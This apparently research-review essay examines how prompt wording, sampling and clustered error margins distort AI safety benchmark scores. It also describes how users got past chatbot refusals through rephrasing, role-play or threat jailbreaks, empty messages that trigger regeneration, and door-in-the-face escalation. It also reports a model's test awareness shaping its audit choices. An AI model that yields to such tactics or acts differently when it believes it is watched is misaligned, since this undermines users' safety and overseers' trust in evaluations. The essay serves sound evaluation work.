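### When artificial scenarios give the same ranking

The blog post also contains the best evidence that artificial prompts can rank models correctly. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts on 15 models from four companies, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each answer was misaligned in any way. For 11 of the models, they could compare the results with published scores from Petri, an audit tool from Anthropic in which one model invents scenarios and plays the user over several messages. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

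This is surprising because the two tests have little in common. WildChat consists mostly of short, everyday conversations, while Petri's scenarios are designed to provoke deception, resistance to oversight and other serious misconduct. Everyday conversations may reveal a general tendency to behave safely that carries over to high-stakes situations. If so, both tests would be good guides to serious misconduct.

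The more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall score depends largely on ordinary failures, such as agreeing too readily or inventing facts. The same failures would show up in WildChat, so the agreement would be weak evidence of how models behave when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. Either way, invented scenarios and real conversations ranked these models in nearly the same order, so artificial prompts can work for ranking.

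This result may not hold for every prompt set. The models come from different generations, and if newer ones are better at everything, almost any two reasonable tests will rank them in the same order. Telling apart two models released in the same month is harder. Petri's scenarios are also long and adapt to the model's answers, so their success does not show that a list of blunt one-line requests would work as well. When Golchin and Wetter reworded such requests, the model that had tied for best on AdvBench came last.

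The judge could also have favoured its own company's models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the order of the 15 models (a correlation of 0.971), but o3 is also an OpenAI model. OpenAI could check WildChat against real traffic only for its own models, so nobody knows whether either test's ranking of other companies' models matches their users' experience.

### How people word harmful requests

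OpenAI publishes only totals from its conversations, so readers can't tell how users worded the requests that led to bad answers. Public chat logs include the messages themselves. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used logs of 15 models from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M to study what users do after a refusal. Chatbots sometimes refuse a prompt that they answer on another occasion, so he could compare users who were refused with users who sent nearly the same message and got an answer.

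He had enough data for 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven of them, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message, and in the other six it had no clear effect. A language model then sorted the 3,046 messages that followed a refusal. Of those that weren't empty, 58% repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% used jailbreak tactics such as role-play or threats. After an answer, only 6.5% of messages used such tactics.

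These percentages cover only users who continued the same conversation after a refusal. Others may have given up or tried again in a new conversation. The 58% also combines exact repeats with new wordings, so it doesn't show how many people softened their request. Still, a test that sends each request only once leaves out what most of these users did after being refused.

Some users got past a refusal without rewording their request. In the logs of an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message made the model try again, and in the conversations that Kireyev spot-checked, the model often then produced what it had just refused. A score based on a single try would have counted those requests as safe.

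Some users in the logs also ask bluntly, but a blunt message in a public log may be another test prompt, written by an amateur. One example Kireyev prints is from a user who asks for something harmful to say while destroying someone else's house. Another user sent almost the same sentence with different details, so both probably came from a template for testing chatbots. Kireyev also warns that the people on these two platforms tend to be enthusiasts and testers.

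How researchers find harmful messages is also a problem. Kireyev kept only first messages that OpenAI's moderation filter scored above a low threshold. This lets in many harmless messages, such as requests for violent fiction. It may also miss indirect requests, if this filter has the weakness that Karne found in seven others. Counting blunt requests among the selected messages would then overstate how common blunt wording is. The same would apply to a company's records of banned accounts if the company found those accounts with a filter.

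A different study, *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), seems at first to show that artificial wording makes no difference. The researchers asked models to translate, summarise or otherwise process harmful texts, most of them written by a language model. To check whether real texts would give different results, they took 200 harmful posts from the message board 4chan and had a language model without safety training rewrite them. A moderation filter still rated 184 of the rewrites harmful.

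The real posts and their rewrites led to harmful output almost equally often across nine tasks. GPT-5.2 produced harmful output in an average of 3.27 of the nine tasks per real post and 3.20 per rewrite. Chu and colleagues tested nine models and found no significant differences between posts and rewrites, the largest being about 0.1 tasks.

The result supports using synthetic texts in that experiment, but it has little bearing on requests. The posts were material for the model to process, and the instruction, such as "translate this", was the same for both versions. The rewriter also kept the meaning close to the original, and the filter removed any version that no longer looked harmful, so the experiment compared two versions of openly harmful text. The result suggests that a sentence doesn't get a different response merely because a machine wrote it. The large effects in rewording experiments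 are therefore more likely to come from the loss of explicit wording than from some general oddity of machine-written text.

To compare test prompts with users' wording directly, researchers would have to take a random sample of conversations and have people read them all, without filtering them first, and rate how openly users state the aim of each harmful request. Researchers could also use these ratings to weight a benchmark score to reflect users' wording. Harmful requests are rare, so the sample would have to be very large, and the readers would still have to guess at the aims of people who don't state them.

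### Health, money and distress

Many people who are at risk have no harmful aim to state or hide. Someone who asks which debt to pay off first, or how to lose weight quickly, is making an ordinary request. Whether the answer is safe depends on facts that may not be in the message, such as an eating disorder or a lack of savings. A given message will come from many different people, so the safety of an answer is an average over them:

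safety of an answer = Σ (share of senders who are in situation u) × (safety of the answer for someone in situation u)

where the sum runs over all situations u. A judge who sees only the message has to imagine a typical sender.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They collected about 2,700 posts from Reddit and used GPT-4o to turn the ones that sought advice into general questions about health and money. People with professional experience in those fields described clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, illness and isolation. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without seeing these descriptions.

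The judge, OpenAI's o3, then scored each answer from 1 to 7, once without a description of the user and once with one. Without the description, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". When the description was of a highly vulnerable user, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". This pattern held for all three models and both subjects. For users of medium vulnerability, the score fell by about a point for answers on health and hardly changed for answers on money.

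All these scores come from a language model acting as a judge, and nobody checked them against the opinions of doctors or financial advisers. The judge might mark an answer down simply because the description of the user sounds worrying. However, a description alone did not lower the scores, which stayed at 5 or rose to 6 for users of low vulnerability. The direction of the effect is therefore believable, but its size depends on this judge and its instructions.

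To test whether the gap would close if users explained their situation, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five personal facts to each question. They asked 100 regular chatbot users per topic which facts they would be most likely to mention, and ten professionals which ones mattered most for safe advice. The two groups largely agreed. On average, their top-five lists had 4.5 facts in common on health and 3.75 on money.

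With the added facts, the score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, but it was still about a point lower than the score from a judge who knew nothing about the user. More natural prompts therefore don't fully solve the problem, because the judge also needs information that the user left out. Real users may leave out even more, since people who rank facts in a survey know they are being asked about disclosure. Someone who is frightened or ashamed may mention none of those facts.

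Low scores of this kind don't always show a fault in the model. A model can't allow for an illness that the user hasn't mentioned, but it can ask a question or add a warning before giving advice that would be dangerous for some people. To check whether it does this, a tester should judge each answer against several possible users, including vulnerable ones.

OpenAI's conversations include some cases of distress, and the forecasts for them were mixed. For self-harm, the simulation predicted 5.5 unsafe replies per 100,000, and the real rate was 3.7. For replies that reinforce delusional or paranoid beliefs, it predicted 3.1, and the real rate was 5.2. For replies that encourage emotional reliance, the real rate was three times the forecast. Reliance can develop over a long relationship with a chatbot, and a simulation that replaces only one reply may miss how the new model would have changed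 the earlier ones. The grader also had only the conversation, so, like Kempermann's judge, it lacked information about users' situations when they had not described them.

### What a sample of conversations misses

A random sample contains few examples of rare harms. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. With about 700,000 conversations, Williams and colleagues could expect to notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in roughly 3 of every 100,000. That assumes their search detected everything that appeared at least ten times. Their main evidence that the search works is that it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1.

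Testers can sample more heavily from conversations where a rare failure is likely, then correct for this when calculating the failure rate, but they have to know which conversations those are. For catastrophic harms such as help with biological weapons, author-written prompts and expert attackers are still necessary, because waiting for enough real examples would be slow and dangerous.

Privacy rules also affect which conversations are included. OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who allow the company to learn from their data. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, the API and conversations with attached files. People with something to hide are probably more likely to use a temporary chat or refuse permission, so the sample may contain too few of the requests that matter most. WildChat's users knew that their conversations would become public,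 so they had even more reason not to mention crimes, illnesses and money troubles.

Past conversations also become less representative as products change. If a new model can control a computer or remember last month's chats, people will ask it for things that nobody asked its predecessor. Their messages will also depend on its answers, but the simulation keeps the old model's side of each conversation. When the new model refuses something the old one answered, the recorded conversation can't show the user trying again. In early experiments, simulating several messages in a row did not noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts, but a model that refuses much more often than its predecessor would be a harder test.

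The best data also belongs to the companies whose models need checking. OpenAI chose the categories, wrote the graders and measured the real rates, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison. Sheahan and Carroll propose that companies test public datasets against their private records, as OpenAI did with WildChat, so that others know how far to trust the public data. Kempermann and colleagues point to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which gives approved researchers access to data from very large online platforms and search engines. If the Act applied to chatbots, researchers could study how vulnerable people ask for help without relying on volunteers.

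## Working out how far a reported score should be discounted

Nobody has published a reliable count of how users word harmful requests, so a reader can't correct a safety score exactly. But a reader who has separate results for each wording can try several mixes of wordings and see how much the score changes.

### Reweighting one model's results

In Karne's rewording experiment, Gemma-4-31B answered 1.9% of the requests in blunt wording, 11.0% in direct wording and 52.6% in indirect wording. "Answered" means that it complied at least once in eight tries. Suppose that a benchmark's authors write 80% of their prompts bluntly and 20% directly, while users word 20% of their harmful requests bluntly, 30% directly and 50% indirectly. Then

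rate on the authors' prompts = 0.8 × 1.9% + 0.2 × 11.0% = 3.7%

rate on users' requests = 0.2 × 1.9% + 0.3 × 11.0% + 0.5 × 52.6% = 30.0%

Both mixes are assumptions, and the users' mix has no data behind it. A reader who finds 50% too high can ask instead how common indirect wording must be before it matters. If all other requests are blunt, the share of indirect requests that brings the rate to 10% is

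(10% − 1.9%) ÷ (52.6% − 1.9%) = 16%

So if only about one harmful request in six were indirect, the true rate would already be more than twice the benchmark's 3.7%.

Gemma's results on the requests in their original wording (335 blunt, 298 direct and 14 indirect) allow a rough check of the method. For that mix, the formula predicts about 46 answers, but Gemma gave 60. Part of the difference may be chance. The formula also assumes that requests authors happened to word directly are otherwise no more likely to be answered than the rest, and that Gemma responds to Claude's versions as it does to the authors' own sentences. An error of two percentage points is small next to the gap between 3.7% and 30.0%, but large enough to make the decimals unreliable.

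Sampling error is also small here, and it matters far less than the choice of mix. With the users' mix held fixed, a sample of 647 requests gives a margin of about two points either way on the 30.0%.

The method needs enough prompts in every wording. If someone had only the original prompts and gave indirect wording a weight of 50%, half the estimate would depend on 14 prompts, which alone would add a margin of error of about 13 points either way. If a published set has no indirect prompts, a reader can only set limits on the overall rate. Suppose a model answers 1.9% of blunt requests, and 16% of users' requests are in a wording nobody tested. The overall rate is then between 1.6%, if the model answers none of the untested requests, and 17.6%, if it answers all of them.

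The number of tries can matter as much as the wording. If Gemma had answered only once in eight tries for each request it answered at all, its average rate on a single try would be 3.7% with the users' mix, the same as its rate over eight tries with the authors' mix.

### Counting requests instead of prompts

Teams often enlarge a prompt set by rewording a small number of original requests, called seeds. Rewordings of one seed tend to succeed or fail together, so the formula for near-copies applies to them too. If a set has ten rewordings of each of 50 seeds, and results for the same seed have a correlation of 0.5, the formula's divisor (the design effect) is 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5. The 500 prompts then provide as much information as about 91 independent ones. For a refusal rate of 90%, this increases the margin of error from ±2.6 to ±6.2 percentage points.

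The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, a guide to experiments that assign whole groups of students to a teaching method, puts most such correlations between 0 and 0.20. At 0.20, the 500 prompts would count as about 179 independent ones. But rewordings of one request are probably more alike than students in one seminar, and results for Anthropic's models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* suggest higher values. MGSM, a maths test, has 250 questions, each in ten languages. Grouping the versions of each question made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error tripled, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.5. A tester should estimate the correlation from the test's own results where possible.

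Adding seeds therefore helps more than adding rewordings. At a correlation of 0.5, 250 seeds in two wordings each give as much information as 333 independent prompts, compared with 91 for 50 seeds in ten wordings each. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives similar advice for trials in medical training, where the number of groups usually matters more than their size.

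A tester can also find the margin of error without estimating the correlation, by resampling whole seeds:

1. Draw 50 seeds at random from the 50 in the set, allowing repeats.
2. Take all ten results for each seed drawn, and calculate the score.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

Karne resampled by request for the same reason. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) shows how much this can widen the interval. Jordan tested whether models become more willing to answer a request after refusing a larger version of it, with 60 requests, each run ten times per condition. Claude Opus 5's compliance rose by 36.5 points, with a 95% interval of 28.2 to 45.0. If the 600 conversations in each condition had been independent, the interval would have been about 31 to 42. Most of the variation came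 from real differences between requests, so running each one more often would not have narrowed the interval much.

If the model never fails, resampling wrongly gives a margin of error of zero, because no resample contains a failure. The usual formula, which relies on the central limit theorem, has the same fault, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) advises against it for small sets. If a model refuses 50 out of 50 independent requests, a one-sided 95% interval still allows a failure rate of up to 5.8%. Testing ten rewordings of each request wouldn't lower that limit if all the rewordings of a request always gave the same result.

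Software such as *evalci* (2026) now calculates clustered margins of error from a table of results, so the arithmetic is no longer much of an obstacle, but many evaluations still appear without any margin.

### What the margin of error leaves out

These methods treat the prompts as a sample of all the prompts the authors could have written. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, found that brain-imaging researchers rarely did this with the words or pictures they showed people, the same mistake Clark had criticised in psychology. In most of the datasets they reanalysed, ignoring the differences between individual stimuli had inflated the test statistics by 50% to 200%. In their simulations, the inflation was worst with many participants and few stimuli. Similarly, a safety test that runs many models, or makes many tries, on a few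 prompts measures the average for those prompts very precisely, but that precision doesn't extend to other prompts.

The remedy is to treat stimuli as random effects, which means estimating how much results vary from one stimulus to the next and including that variation in the margin of error. Benchmark authors don't pick their prompts at random, but *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) argues that random selection isn't necessary, as long as the researcher could have chosen other stimuli.

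That argument justifies a wider margin, but the margin still covers only the kind of prompt the authors would have written. A benchmark could report 3.7% with a carefully calculated margin of two percentage points, and the rate for users could still be 30.0%.

### Different claims need different corrections

No single factor can be used to discount every benchmark score, because the factor differs even between two models given the same requests. Karne's second model, Qwen3-32B, answered 4.2%, 17.6% and 74.5% of the requests in the three wordings. Its overall rate is 6.9% with the authors' mix of wordings and 43.4% with the users' mix, which is 6.3 times as high, compared with 8.1 times for Gemma. Multiplying Qwen's benchmark score by Gemma's factor would give about 55%, which is too high, and adding Gemma's difference of 26 points would give 33%, which is too low.

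Changing the mix may change a ranking. The invented figures below are rates of harmful answers for the same two mixes as before.

| Model | Blunt | Direct | Indirect | Authors' mix | Users' mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 5% | 50% | 1.8% | 26.7% |
| B | 3% | 8% | 30% | 4.0% | 18.0% |
| C | 4% | 12% | 60% | 5.6% | 34.4% |

Models A and B both do better than C in every wording, so no mix of wordings can put C ahead of either. Model A does better than B on the authors' prompts but worse on users' requests. If users' requests are all either blunt or indirect, B is the safer model once more than 9% are indirect. A buyer could therefore rule out C from the benchmark alone, but would need the results for each wording to choose between A and B.

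In Jordan's experiment, the order of two models' compliance rates reversed after a change in the conversation, not in the wording. When users asked directly, Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol answered 58.8%. After each model had refused a larger version of the request, Opus 5 answered 65.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol answered 43.3%. Jordan had selected requests that Opus 5 sometimes refused, which probably lowered its starting rate, but this doesn't explain why the two models' rates moved in opposite directions. The requests asked for negative opinions about institutions, so the result isn't evidence about help with serious crimes. On requests from public benchmarks that the models sometimes refused, making a larger request first did not significantly raise any model's compliance.

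A tester can compare two models more precisely by sending them the same prompts and calculating the difference prompt by prompt, because hard prompts tend to be hard for both. If each model's score has a standard error of 2 points, the formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives the difference a standard error of 2.8 points for separate sets of prompts, and 2.0 points for shared prompts on which the scores have a correlation of 0.5. Pairing also helps when a tester compares two wordings of each request.

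Neither mix helps with a claim about determined attackers. In Karne's experiment, an attacker who tried all three versions of each request eight times would have got an answer from Gemma to 356 of the 647 requests, or 55%. That is a minimum, because a real attacker could also write new versions after each refusal, so a claim about determined attackers requires a live test.

### What a report should state

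A reader can make these corrections only if the report includes:

- who wrote the prompts, how many writers there were, and what they worked from, such as a policy, an older benchmark or real conversations
- who had seen the prompts, or the instructions for writing them, before the builders froze the system
- how many distinct requests the set contains, and how many prompts are in each wording
- the results for each wording, with the number of tries per prompt and a margin of error that groups rewordings of the same request
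- the results on harmless requests in the same wordings

Two system cards from September 2026 disclose some of this.

| | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | For tests with long conversations, policy experts described the user and a Claude model wrote the user's messages | Users, in conversations that earlier models handled badly, and attacker models for the fixed jailbreak tests |
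| Independence | The outside firm Gray Swan created some of the attack tasks | Half the fixed jailbreak prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data |
| Wording | Separate tests for clear requests, ambiguous requests and conversations that gradually turn harmful | Separate tests in which the user's intent is only implied |
| Harmless controls | Requests from the same 16 policy areas and seven languages | A check for refusals of legitimate requests |
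| Margins of error | Stated for the overall rates | Stated for the fixed jailbreak tests |

Anthropic and OpenAI both disclose more than a single percentage, and both test implied intent. But Anthropic reports its overall rates by model and product, and OpenAI reports its main results by type of harm, so a reader can't recalculate either company's results for a different mix of wordings. Comparing the separate tests doesn't solve this, because they differ in more than wording.

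A reported margin of error can also be too narrow. Anthropic reports a harmless response rate of 99.53% for Fable 5.1 on its consumer site, plus or minus 0.08 points. If that is a conventional 95% margin, it would require about 28,000 independent answers. Translations of the same prompt and repeated tries aren't independent, so if Anthropic counted them as independent, the margin should be wider.

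The effect could be larger in Anthropic's new test of influence operations, which has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. If results within a scenario had a correlation of 0.5, the 160 conversations would give about as much information as 29 independent ones. A score of 90% would then have a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

In an independent test, Gray Swan's automated attacker got no useful information from Fable 5.1 on 100 harmful queries. If the queries were statistically independent, the attacker's true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, and that limit applies only to this attacker and similar queries.

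Six days after releasing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI updated it to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training the model. Readers need the same information about harmful prompts to tell whether a test measures general caution or familiarity with the prompts.

Readers of the newer card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, also can't correct its audit results for the model's awareness of being tested. In 43% of the automated audits, Anthropic's judge found that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a choice it made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the card contains almost no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore know that the audit results may be biased, but not in which direction.

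### An order of work for a small budget

A company with its own user conversations can skip the reweighting and replay a random sample, as Williams and colleagues did. A team without such data can still learn a lot from 50 requests:

1. Decide whether the test should support a rate, a ranking or a claim about attackers. For the last of these, spend the money on skilled people and a live test instead.
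2. Read the existing prompts, set aside repeated requests, and mark each prompt as blunt, direct or indirect. This takes a day at most and may show that the set has no indirect prompts at all.
3. Choose 50 different requests that cover the most important harms.
4. Ask several people outside the team to write a new blunt version and an indirect version of each, along with harmless messages in both styles. Have someone else check that the intent is unchanged.
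5. Freeze the system, run every prompt the same number of times, and judge the answers against the original requests.
6. Report the results by wording, resample by request, and recalculate the overall rate for several mixes.

Fifty requests would be enough to detect a gap as large as Karne's 51 points between blunt and indirect wording, with a margin of about 14 points either way, but too few to establish a gap of five points. The harmless messages could reveal a high rate of false alarms but couldn't confirm a rate as low as 1%. To check for a rate that low, the team could use thousands of ordinary conversations from a public collection such as WildChat.
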